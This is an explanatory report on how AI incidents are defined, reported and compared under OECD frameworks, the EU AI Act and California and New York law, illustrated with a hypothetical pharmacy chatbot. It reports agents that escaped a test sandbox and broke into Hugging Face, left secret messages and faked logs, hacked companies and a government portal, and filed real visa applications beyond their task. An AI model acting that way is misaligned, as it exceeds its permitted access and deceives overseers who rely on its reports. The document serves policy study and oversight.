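# AI incident reporting and risk assessment: describing AI systems so that incident data can be compared

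## What AI incident reports are and why they need shared descriptions

An AI incident report is a record of an event in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system caused harm or could have caused it. Companies send these reports to public authorities, in some places because the law requires it, while journalists, researchers and members of the public send them to open databases. The practice comes from aviation, where people who had no part in a failure study the record of it to keep it from happening again. People can learn one such lesson from a single report, but an analyst must compare many reports to find out which kinds of AI system fail often, or whether a fault in one country has appeared in another. This comparison is possible only if the people who wrote the reports described the systems in the same terms.

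Suppose that a software firm sells pharmacies a chat assistant called DoseDesk, which answers customers' questions about medicines using Larch 3, a language model the firm rents from a larger AI developer. One week DoseDesk starts to give adult doses when parents ask about children's medicines. In country A, a pharmacy chain reports to the health regulator that "DoseDesk, version 2.1" gave a wrong dose and that two children went to hospital. In country B, a pharmacist spots the same error before anyone takes the medicine and complains to the model's developer, which reports to the national AI authority that "Larch 3" produced unsafe medical advice. The two authorities later exchange their files, but a search for either name finds only one of the reports, and nothing in the files connects them. So nobody asks whether the fault lies in DoseDesk's own instructions or in Larch 3, where it may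 also affect other products built on the model.

To match and compare the two reports, the authorities would need an agreed definition of the events to report, an agreed way to describe the system, consistent sorting of reports into categories, and a figure for how much people used the product. Any one of these can be missing even when the others are in place.

### The same definition of an event

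The pharmacy chain reported an injury. The developer reported an error that hurt nobody, which some rules would not have required it to report. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly high-income countries, has separate terms for the two. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems leads, directly or indirectly, to harm. The harm may be to people's health, to the running of critical infrastructure, to human rights and other legally protected rights, or to property, communities or the environment. Perset and Aranda interpret these categories broadly, so health includes mental health, and harm to property includes a company's financial losses and reputational damage. Harm from deliberate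 misuse counts, as does harm from development alone, since training a model on proprietary material could infringe copyright before anyone uses the model.

An AI hazard is an event in which an AI system could plausibly lead to an incident. The OECD counts near misses, events that almost caused harm, as hazards, so country A's report would describe an incident and country B's a hazard. A serious incident involves a death, serious harm to health or comparable damage, and lawmakers have tended to require reporting at about this level.

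Other bodies use the same words differently. The Partnership on AI's *When AI Systems Fail*, which introduces a public database of AI failures, explains that in aviation a cockpit fire is an incident if the crew quickly puts it out and an accident if it burns them. An aviation "incident" is therefore close to an OECD "hazard". United States federal guidance of October 2026 uses "incident" in another sense. Its central term, as described in Hoefer (2026), *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, is the "super intelligence control incident", in which an agent (an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself) takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's controls. Such an event counts even if it affects no one outside the developer.

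Real cases have already shown that definitions of a reportable incident differ. In 2026, agents built by OpenAI escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance research institute GovAI, OpenAI notified the European Union's authorities, while California officials said the event did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. Differences between the two places' counts of mandatory reports would therefore reflect their legal definitions as much as their safety records.

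### The same description of the system

Both names in the pharmacy case were correct. A model is the trained component that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. An AI system is what people use, and it consists of one or more models plus the instructions, data, software and interface around them. A deployment is a particular organisation's use of a system for a particular purpose. Larch 3 is a model, DoseDesk is a system, and the pharmacy chain's use of DoseDesk is a deployment. Larch 3 is also a general-purpose AI model, which means that it can perform many tasks and that different firms can build it into many products.

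The firm that supplies DoseDesk is its provider, and the pharmacy chain is its deployer. These two companies and the model's developer each know different things about the event. The chain knows which customers were harmed but may never have heard of Larch 3. The developer knows which version of Larch was running that week but may not know which shops were using it. A report from either the chain or the developer will be incomplete unless the form asks for details the reporter would not think to mention.

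The OECD's *Framework for the Classification of AI Systems* (2022), which describes systems along five dimensions, distinguishes AI "in the lab" from AI "in the field". People can describe a system's data, model and task before deployment, but its economic setting and the people it affects become clear only in the field. A deployed system may also keep changing as its users, data and capabilities change, so a description needs a version and a date to show which state of the system it covers.

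Some AI incidents happen during testing but have effects outside the company. Hoefer recounts one from Anthropic, another AI developer, in which a model being tested was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department website and submitted it there. Over two separate months, it filed 20 incomplete visa applications. An incident report form designed for deployed products, with questions about the industry and the breadth of deployment, would fit this case badly because there was no customer and no product on the market.

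System characteristics are the properties of a system or its deployment that a report can record. They include the system's task, its version, the sector in which it works and its autonomy level, which is how far it can act without a person's approval. A common vocabulary is a set of these characteristics, with agreed definitions and permitted answers, that many reporters share. Having one does not guarantee that reports will match. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) includes an optional free-text field for the name and version of the system or product, but no field for the name of the underlying model. The two pharmacy reports could both comply with this framework and still have no system, product or model name in common.

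Cybersecurity has a partial remedy in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures system, which gives each publicly disclosed software weakness an identifier that everyone can cite. The Partnership on AI counted more than 141,000 entries in that system and named it as one of two inspirations for the database. A shared identifier would have linked the two Larch reports. But before giving two reports the same identifier, someone must recognise that they concern the same fault, and that requires good enough descriptions.

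### The same coding

A schema is the list of fields in a report and the form each answer takes, such as a date, a choice from a menu or a paragraph of free text. Perset and colleagues prefer menus and yes-or-no questions for data meant to be compared, because everyone chooses from the same answers. With free text, one reporter might write "DoseDesk 2.1", another "Dose Desk" and a third "pharmacy chatbot", and a computer search would treat them as three products.

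A taxonomy is a set of categories for sorting incidents after they happen. The AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies* includes one from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that classifies harms and the sector of deployment. Another, called Goals, Methods and Failures, sorts incidents by the system's purpose, the technology it used and the technical failure behind the event. The person or program that assigns a report to categories is called a coder.

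Two coders with the same taxonomy and the same report may still disagree. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a small trial in which two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently classified ten incidents, using the same instructions and only the reports. Their agreement on the severity of harm was 0.31, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Statisticians conventionally call this level "fair". Ten incidents are too few to estimate agreement precisely, but officials in two countries, with different forms and legal traditions, would probably do no better than trained reviewers working from identical text. One might record the children's night in hospital as serious harm and the other as minor harm with a full recovery.

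### A known amount of use

Suppose the authorities have solved all of this, and country A now holds 12 matching reports about DoseDesk while country B holds three. If customers held 600,000 conversations with the product in A and 50,000 in B, then B has fewer reports but a higher rate, at 60 per million conversations compared with 20 in A. The amount of use in which incidents could have occurred is called the exposure. Incident reports seldom include it, because a person who reports one failure has no reason to know how many conversations went well.

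A rising incident count is hard to interpret without data on exposure, meaning how much AI is used. *AI Incidents Analysis and Trends* (2026), a conference presentation of OECD data drawn from the news, found that the number of reported AI incidents was growing while their share of all AI-related news events held steady. This share is a useful correction to the raw count, but it adjusts for the volume of news, not the amount of use. A steady share is therefore compatible with AI becoming either safer or more dangerous per hour of use.

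### Who reports to whom

A reporting regime is the set of rules, forms and bodies through which incident reports pass. Some regimes include legal duties to report, and *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) surveys the current duties for advanced AI. In the European Union, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the AI Office, a body of the European Commission. California requires frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, to report critical safety incidents, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect at the start of 2027. No US federal law clearly requires companies to report when their systems break out of a test environment, although the October 2026 guidance sets up voluntary channels for reporting to three federal agencies.

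News of an event also reaches the public by other routes, often late. Fischer and Presta describe how Google's Gemini model hacked three companies during a test by an outside laboratory, and how Google told the public nearly two months later, after *The Wall Street Journal* had asked for comment. For anyone outside government, public collections built largely from news and volunteers' submissions are the main source of comparable records. Four of them recur in research on the subject:

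- The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit organisation called the Responsible AI Collaborative, accepts submissions from anyone, which its editors then review, and it asks people to submit an event when in doubt.
- The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor collects press reports automatically: the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that language models sort news events into incidents, hazards and unrelated matter.
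- The AIAAIC Repository, which according to the OECD's *AIAAIC Repository* catalogue entry began in June 2019 as a private project on reputational risk, covers controversies as well as incidents, and algorithms and automation as well as AI.
- The MIT AI Incident Tracker gathers no events of its own; it uses a language model to classify about 1,600 incidents from the AI Incident Database by risk, cause and severity of harm, as the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* sets out.

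The tracker reuses the database's records, so a trend that appears in both counts as only one piece of evidence. The general public also contributes less to these collections than one might expect from an open submission form. The AI Incident Database credits its lead editor, Daniel Atherton, with 902 new incidents and all anonymous contributors combined with 156.

### Agreeing on terms before the schemes exist

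The OECD began by describing AI systems and turned to incidents later. Its 2022 classification framework was chiefly a tool to help policymakers characterise a system in a particular project, but its intended uses also included risk assessment and a common framework for reporting AI incidents. In the final chapter, the OECD proposed a global incident tracker as a next step and expected the tracker's evidence to help calibrate the criteria for judging how risky a system is.

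In January 2023 the OECD formally established an expert group to develop a reporting framework and an incident monitor. The monitor entered its first phase that year, using press reports because companies do not disclose many incidents. The OECD's *AI Incidents* overview calls the monitor a "reality check" on whether the definitions and the framework work. The definitions appeared in May 2024. They drew on a review of more than 30 frameworks, standards and legal instruments and, according to the OECD's *Name it to tame it*, on over 18 months of deliberation among experts and policymakers. The common reporting framework followed in 2025. Perset and colleagues gathered 88 candidate criteria from four resources, including the classification framework and the AI Incident Database, and kept 29, of which seven are mandatory.

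Perset and colleagues called the work urgent because, they wrote, aligning national schemes after governments had built them would be "costly and inefficient". They did not estimate the cost, but a country that changes its categories has to rewrite its forms, retrain its staff and reclassify its old reports. If nobody asked for the model's name at the time, it may be impossible to recover. The OECD had a mild version of this problem when it changed the monitor's classification method in November 2024 and then had to annotate earlier incidents again to make them consistent with new ones.

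Governments have only partly followed that order of events. The OECD modelled its definition of a serious incident on the draft of the EU's AI Act, so the two definitions are closely aligned. American states and federal agencies have since written their own terms, such as "critical safety incident" and "control incident", which do not correspond to the OECD's categories. The OECD does not ask governments to give up such terms. It designed the framework to complement national rules, and its definitions let each jurisdiction decide which incidents and hazards to address.

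## Deciding which events must be reported

Every reporting regime needs a rule for which events people must report, and the right rule depends on what the authorities want the reports for. Officials who want to hold a company responsible need only a few reports, each with a named company and an established harm. Engineers trying to prevent the next failure would rather have thousands of reports of near misses, even if no companies are named.

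### Purpose comes before threshold

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed incident reporting in nine US industries, including aviation, nuclear power, healthcare and rail. They describe the design of any such regime as seven choices:

- the policy goal, which is either learning or accountability
- who sends reports and who receives them
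- the type of incident, which may concern safety, rights or security
- how far the risk must have developed, from a flaw in the system to a near miss to actual harm
- whether reporting is voluntary or mandatory
- who, if anyone, may know the reporter's identity
- what the recipient does afterwards, such as sharing the findings or penalising the company

The goal of a reporting system largely determines the other six design choices. Governments that want accountability usually require companies to report actual harm to a regulator that can penalise them. Governments that want to learn from incidents usually invite reports of near misses as well and protect the people who send them. Wei and Heim found that few regimes achieve both goals, because people who fear a fine do not volunteer their mistakes.

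Wei and Heim's main example of a learning regime is the US Aviation Safety Reporting System. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates airlines, so it had NASA, which has no power over them, run the system. NASA removes identifying details, and the FAA cannot use the reports for enforcement, with certain exceptions. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975. The Federal Railroad Administration later set up a similar programme, also under NASA, but only 23 of the country's 800 railroad companies took part. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be more willing to take part than the railroads were, because they compete fiercely and already share little about their models.

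Lawmakers want incident reporting to provide early warning, a goal missing from Wei and Heim's list. The European Commission names early detection of risks and quick action among the aims of Article 73 of the EU AI Act, which covers incidents involving high-risk AI systems. A warning is useful only while someone can still act on it, so reports need to arrive within hours or days and go to a recipient with emergency powers, with some tolerance for early errors. Establishing fault can take months, which conflicts with such short deadlines. Both the EU and California ease this conflict by letting companies send a short report first and add to it later.

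### The main legal duties

Four reporting duties matter most for advanced AI. Two are in the EU's AI Act, one is in California's SB 53, and one is in New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Each applies only to a certain class of AI and kind of event.

Both EU duties concern "serious incidents". *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes these as incidents or malfunctions that directly or indirectly lead to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

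California's term is the "critical safety incident". The statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces in an unofficial copy, lists four kinds:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), or alters or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
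- A frontier model deceives its developer in order to get round controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. New York's legislature first wrote its own threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, but Sidhu and colleagues report that the final act uses California's definition.

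| Duty | Who must report | Event | Deadline | Recipient | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems on the EU market | Serious incident | 15 days; 10 days for a death; 2 days for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | National market surveillance authority, or the AI Office for some systems | 2 August 2026, but the high-risk rules start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
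| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk | Serious incident | Without undue delay | AI Office | In application; enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, an appropriate authority such as the police | 1 January 2026 |
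| New York, RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | New state office | 1 January 2027 |

The time limits in Article 73 are maximums. A provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link between its system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The 15-day period starts when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" learns of the incident. If DoseDesk were a high-risk system, the period could start when a parent complained to the pharmacy chain, even if the chain took a week to tell the software firm.

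Article 73 has technically applied since August 2026, but probably no one has to report under it yet. The EU amended the AI Act that summer, and White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives 27 July as the date the changes took effect. The adopted text (Council of the EU, 2026) postpones three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, for example in biometric identification or the courts, and from 2 August 2028 to those in regulated products. Article 73 is in a different chapter, so its date did not change. However, the postponed sections include the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, and until those rules apply it is hard to see who could owe a report. The law firm Pinsent Masons simply listed incident reporting among the high-risk duties when it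 described the planned delay.

The high-risk rules will apply to systems put on the market before the new dates only if their design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities are an exception and must comply by August 2030. So for some years, Article 73 reports will come disproportionately from new and redesigned products.

Providers are also waiting for guidance that the Act required the Commission to issue by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft that September and took comments until 7 November. The law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from August 2026. The Commission later listed the guidance as still in preparation, and it does not appear to have published a final version by early December 2026.

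The amendment also changed where some reports go. When one company develops both the general-purpose model and the system built on it, it will generally report to the AI Office instead of a national authority. DoseDesk's supplier rents its model from another company, so it would still report to a national authority. If the developer of Larch 3 launched its own pharmacy assistant, it would report an identical error to the AI Office.

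New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a client alert from the firm Wiley, highlights the act's 72-hour reporting deadline as a difference from California's 15 days. A developer with models in both states will in practice have to meet the shorter deadline.

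The US federal government has so far demanded disclosure without a clear legal duty behind its demands. After Anthropic disclosed its model's visa applications in October 2026, a White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. Hoefer reports that the task force then put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing the disclosure process. Federal agencies issued voluntary guidance the next day. It excludes events caused primarily by an outsider's instructions to the agent, so an agent hijacked by an attacker would not count as a control incident.

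In September 2026, the Australian government was consulting on national standards for AI companies and data centres, which could include a duty to report "rogue AI" incidents, according to the newsletter writer cmwlsn (2026) in *AI companies would need to report 'rogue' incidents under proposed laws*. Fischer and Presta recount that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and then wrote to a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Setting a deadline and naming a recipient for reports are simple ways to address both problems.

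### The Hugging Face breach under two laws

The Hugging Face breach happened in the summer of 2026, while OpenAI was running an internal evaluation of how well its models could hack. The agents were apparently looking for the answers to the test, and nobody had told them to attack another company. There were no reported deaths or injuries.

At a hearing on 10 August, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services said that the event "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Most of the statute's definition sets a minimum level of harm, which explains why. Theft of weights and loss of control count only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. The definition of catastrophic risk includes autonomous cyberattacks, but only those involving more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

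That leaves deception of the developer, which counts even if nobody is hurt. SB 53 excludes evaluations designed to elicit such deception, but OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the exclusion more broadly, stating that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. In late August, after the hearing, the research non-profit METR reported that agents had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their activity logs. A lawyer could argue from this that the exclusion did not apply, but would still have to show that the deception demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk", and the statute contains no test for that.

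Exclusions like this one can matter a great deal. Wei and Heim cite research on US data breach laws, some of which exempted encrypted data. Companies covered by the exemption did not report breaches even when the thieves had taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

The EU's definition of a serious incident sets no minimum number of casualties or sum of money and makes no exception for evaluations. Serious harm to property is enough, as is a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. OpenAI notified the AI Office, but commentators disagree about whether it had to. Fischer and Presta think the definition arguably would not cover the attack, since it caused none of the listed harms. The Commission's non-binding guidance includes cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident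 Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that the breach was reportable but that future ones may not be. The AI Office found OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, which suggests that it too considers the event within its remit.

The argument that later events may escape reporting rests partly on the phrase "placed on the market". Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), an analysis of the Commission's first requests for information under its new powers, explains that the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and that its definition of a provider depends on placing a model on the market. The duty to report serious incidents falls on providers of general-purpose AI models, so a developer could argue that it need not report incidents involving a model it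 is still testing and may never release. Huxiu treats this as open to interpretation, not as a settled exemption.

OpenAI attributed the Hugging Face breach to a combination of models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one it had not yet released. The argument would have been stronger if only unreleased models had taken part. The question is likely to come up again, because a growing number of these events happen during testing. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the EU considers its existing powers adequate, while legal experts question how far those powers extend.

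California's law, by contrast, covers frontier models whether or not they have been released, but the harm must usually be extreme before an incident has to be reported. The law applies as soon as a developer has started training a frontier model, and the state's reporting form must include a question about whether an incident involved internal use. An unreleased model that broke into another company's systems and injured nobody could fall outside both laws.

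There are already signs that companies read the EU duty narrowly. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported that OpenAI filed no formal incident report about a separate event known as RubyGems, although the AI Office knew of it and was in contact with the company. In late November, the Commission was questioning both OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). California's attorney general has opened an investigation into the Hugging Face breach, and OpenAI's leaders have called for the state's SB 53 to be strengthened.

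### Near misses and small harms

Most of the reporting triggers in these laws require harm, and safety researchers have long argued that this excludes the most plentiful evidence. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm, 18% did minor or temporary harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. Another estimate is that up to 300 near misses occur for every harmful event. If AI resembled hospitals, a regime limited to serious harm would miss at least 99% of safety events. Nobody yet knows the ratio for AI, and it surely differs between a chatbot and a self-driving car, but the argument would fail only if the ratio were very different from that in hospitals.

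GovAI recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. Under that approach, the Hugging Face breach would have been reportable in California whether or not anyone was hurt.

The main objection is that there would be too many reports. Wei and Heim warn that if the threshold is too low, reports of little use can overwhelm the people who have to read them, and product complaints can draw attention away from safety problems. This is a particular danger for AI because a widely used chatbot gives millions of answers a day, and almost any wrong answer about medicine, money or the law could have caused harm if someone had relied on it. A duty to report everything that could have caused harm would be unworkable. After the Hugging Face breach, California's Office of Emergency Services similarly said that SB 53 was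 not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

A second objection is that legal risk may discourage candour. A good near-miss report explains which safeguard failed and when the engineers knew, and Hoefer points out that this is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to a safety researcher. Wei and Heim find a consensus in the literature that people who report their own near misses should not be punished, and GovAI proposes to pilot "safe harbor" arrangements to reward early, honest reports.

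A narrower definition could probably solve the volume problem. The federal guidance of October 2026 defines a control near miss as an event that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. This includes cases where an agent defeats one safeguard before another stops it, but excludes ordinary wrong answers. Developers already have reason to log such events, and there should be few enough for officials to read. Whether to make reporting mandatory is harder to decide. The railroads' lack of interest suggests that regulators should not rely on goodwill. But recent AI incidents have mostly come to light because companies chose to disclose them, and a poorly designed mandate could make those companies more guarded. Requiring only the largest developers to report, and only control near misses, while protecting prompt reports from penalties, would carry the least risk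 of either low participation or less openness.

Small harms can add up even when no single one has to be reported. If DoseDesk's slightly excessive doses made 5,000 children feel sick for an afternoon, no single case would amount to serious harm to health, and the supplier might never have to report any of them. California's threshold has the same effect at a larger scale. Wei and Heim mention an AI-assisted scam that took $25.6 million. If a frontier model committed forty such thefts by itself, the total would exceed $1 billion, but the company might not have to report any of them because the statute counts damage from "a single incident".

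Reporting every minor complaint, such as an upset stomach, separately would take more work than it was worth. Suppliers could instead regularly report the number of minor complaints of each type, which would take little effort and still reveal a sudden rise.

### Smaller developers, open models and agents

California and New York require developers of frontier models to report incidents. California defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Its statute encourages but does not require these developers to report critical safety incidents involving their smaller general-purpose models. Companies that make only smaller models have no duty to report. Members of the public can submit reports through the same portal as developers, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*.

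Critics say that computing power is a poor guide to danger. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that DeepSeek's latest models fell below California's threshold, although US government tests had found them far easier to hijack than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. It added that more efficient training could bring more capable and riskier models below the threshold. California's legislature wrote in the law that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks and that new legislation might then be necessary.

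Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that no computing threshold can account for agents, because what an agent can do depends on its autonomy, tools and surroundings as well as its model. By early 2026 developers had released hundreds of thousands of agent tools, and half of the agents people downloaded were meant to work in unconstrained environments. Matias and Zhang also point to openly available models, which anyone can download and run privately. In June 2026 researchers at the University of Toronto showed that such models could power a self-spreading computer worm. The original developer of an open model cannot see how people use it, so few incidents involving the model will be reported if only the developer has a duty to report them.

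Under New York's RAISE Act, a developer reporting an incident that involves a model modified by an unaffiliated party may describe the limits of its own knowledge, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The developer therefore doesn't have to guess, but the report may still lack the missing information. Matias and Zhang would extend the reporting duty to the companies that adapt and deploy models. A European survey that Wei and Heim cite suggests that those companies would often be the first to learn of a problem. Of consumers who had a problem with a product, 81% told the retailer or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and 10% told a government agency.

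The computing threshold has the advantage that people can apply it. When California's Department of Technology reviews the law's definitions each year, it must consider whether developers can tell before training begins that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can check this. Developers can judge computing power reasonably well in advance. They are much less able to judge autonomy, tools and context, which may become clear only after a customer has connected the model to other systems. A broad reporting duty would also fall on small firms with no compliance staff, an outcome California's legislature expressly wanted to avoid.

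The two approaches can work together. A computing threshold suits duties that begin before release, such as publishing a safety plan. Lawmakers could base incident reporting on use and autonomy without requiring anyone to predict them, because the duty to report begins after an incident, when the company that deployed the agent knows what the agent had permission to do.

### Counting one fault that harms many people

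A definition of a reportable event also has to determine where one event ends and the next begins. Sidhu and colleagues list this among the field's open problems, asking whether a recurring failure is one incident or many, and how to count harm that one model causes across many people or deployments.

Suppose a faulty update to Larch 3 goes uncorrected for a week. DoseDesk and two rival products run on the model, and 40 pharmacy chains use one of the three. During that week, 300 parents receive a wrong dose and 12 children fall ill. Each of the following counts is correct.

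| What counts as one incident | Number | What the number is good for |
|---|---|---|
| The underlying fault | 1 | Finding and fixing causes |
| Each affected product | 3 | Deciding which products to correct or withdraw |
| Each deployment | 40 | Knowing which organisations to warn |
| Each wrong answer | 300 | Measuring how often the system fails |
| Each person harmed | 12 | Measuring total harm |

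Existing laws and definitions count incidents in different units. The OECD's definition allows a "series of events" to be one incident. SB 53 refers to an incident "pertaining to one or more" frontier models, so one report can cover several models. This suits the Hugging Face breach, in which three models, about 700 agents and more than 17,000 automated actions were part of what is generally described as a single attack. Article 73 sends reports to the authorities of each member state where the incident occurred, and each authority must notify the Commission. A fault that caused serious harm in four countries could therefore lead to four notifications to the Commission.

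Whether there is a duty to report can depend on how officials count incidents. The damage from the 40 thefts described earlier would pass California's $1 billion threshold if officials counted them as one incident, on the grounds that one model committed them through one fault, but not if they counted each theft separately. The statute does not define "single incident", and no public case has yet tested its meaning.

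The safest rule is to record the smallest identifiable event, link events that share a fault, and state the unit counted with every published total. Analysts can then merge 300 linked records into one if they need to, whereas they could not recover 300 cases from a single record of "several" wrong doses.

### How legal scope can look like safety

The terms that determine who must report describe AI systems in different ways. "High-risk" mostly refers to a system's use, or to the product that contains it. In California, "frontier" refers to the computing power used to train a model. "Systemic risk" is the EU's label for the most powerful general-purpose models. Other criteria concern the developer rather than the technology. SB 53 reserves its heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework, for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Morrison Foerster's *New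 York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that New York has replaced its computing-power test for large developers with a revenue test.

Suppose DoseDesk gives a wrong dose and a child dies. If EU law classes DoseDesk as high-risk, Article 73 requires its supplier to report the death within 10 days. Otherwise, Article 73 imposes no duty, although the developer of Larch 3 may have one under Article 55 if its model carries systemic risk. In California, probably no one would have to report the death, even if Larch 3 is a frontier model, because a wrong answer to a parent is hardly a loss of control and one death is far below the catastrophic threshold. A researcher who compared only mandatory reports would find the death in the European data but not in the Californian data, even though the product and the error were the same.

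The same illusion can arise within one jurisdiction. In the EU, an old hiring tool whose design has not changed may generate no mandatory reports while a newer competitor generates several, only because the old tool went on sale earlier. A researcher could compare the two fairly only if the records showed when each system entered the market and the researcher knew which supplier had a duty to report.

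A report should record the facts behind a legal label as well as the label itself, because labels change more often than facts do. Those facts are what the system was for, roughly how much computing power went into the model, whether the developer had released it, and which law, if any, required the report. California's Department of Technology, for example, must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definition of a frontier model. If the legislature raised the computing-power threshold in that definition, the developers of some models would no longer have to report on them, and the state's incident count could fall even though no model had become safer.

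## Describing the AI system involved

Legal labels such as "high-risk" and "frontier" are based on system characteristics, and the OECD has published two lists of these. Its 2022 classification framework describes an AI system by 37 criteria, whether or not an incident has occurred. Its 2025 common reporting framework describes an incident by 29 criteria, about a dozen of which concern the system. Analysts use such descriptions to recognise when several reports concern the same system and to group different systems of a similar kind, such as chatbots. The OECD's lists are much better for grouping similar systems than for recognising the same system across reports.

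### The OECD's five dimensions

The OECD tried out its classification framework on several systems, including a typical credit-scoring system, which helps a bank judge whether a loan applicant will repay. The answers for that system illustrate the information recorded under each of the framework's five dimensions.

People and Planet covers the people who use a system, the people it affects and the choices open to them. An analyst can use it to ask who might be harmed and whether they could have avoided or reversed the harm. Bank employees use the credit scorer, but loan applicants bear most of the consequences of a wrong score. The OECD classes the employees as amateurs, meaning users without training. Under "optionality", the framework offers four answers: people cannot opt out of the system's output, can opt out, can challenge or correct it, or can reverse it afterwards. Loan applicants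 cannot opt out. The OECD also lists possible effects on their rights, including equal treatment and property. Its answer on well-being is less convincing because it includes environmental quality and work-life balance but omits housing and income. Both are on the OECD's own checklist, and a refused loan would affect them most directly.

Economic Context covers the system's sector, business function (such as logistics or hiring), business model, breadth of deployment and technological maturity, and whether essential services depend on it. These details help show how much would stop working if the system failed and how far the damage could spread. Sector and importance to essential services need separate fields because a system can work in a critical sector without performing a critical function, as a hospital's time-tracking software does. The credit scorer belongs to finance and insurance,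 supports sales and customer service, and would affect essential services if it broke down.

Breadth of deployment has four levels: pilot, narrow, broad and widespread. "Narrow" means one company or one small region, and "widespread" means several countries and sectors. A bank's assistant with 20 million customers could therefore count as narrow, while a little-used tool with a few clients in different countries and industries could count as widespread. The field gives some indication of where a fault might appear, but it is a poor measure of how many people are exposed to the system.

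Data and Input covers both the data that developers used to build the system and the data it receives in use. Either can create risk if it is wrong, unrepresentative, out of date or private. The credit scorer combines rules written by experts, details supplied by the applicant, observed payments and scores derived from other data. Some of this data never changes, some of it, such as a salary, changes occasionally, and some arrives in real time. The OECD judged the data appropriate but entered "quality unknown". If the scores turned out to discriminate against women, an investigator would want to know early on how good the data was, but an outsider probably couldn't tell them.

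AI Model covers how the model works and how its developers built it. A model may follow rules that people wrote, patterns it learned from data, or both. Other criteria cover whether it keeps learning in use and whether its output is partly random. These details help establish whether anyone can explain, reproduce and repair a fault. The credit scorer combines rules with learned patterns and adapts to incoming data, so two reports six months apart could describe different behaviour under the same product name.

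This dimension also helps identify who should make the repair. A developer may offer many customers the same finished model, let them customise it, or train one specially for a single client. The OECD expects the developer to manage most of the risk in a shared model, and much of that responsibility to move to any organisation that retrains it. If DoseDesk's supplier uses Larch 3 unchanged, Larch's developer is most likely to be able to correct a fault in the model. If the supplier has retrained it on pharmacy leaflets, the supplier should first check whether the retraining caused the fault.

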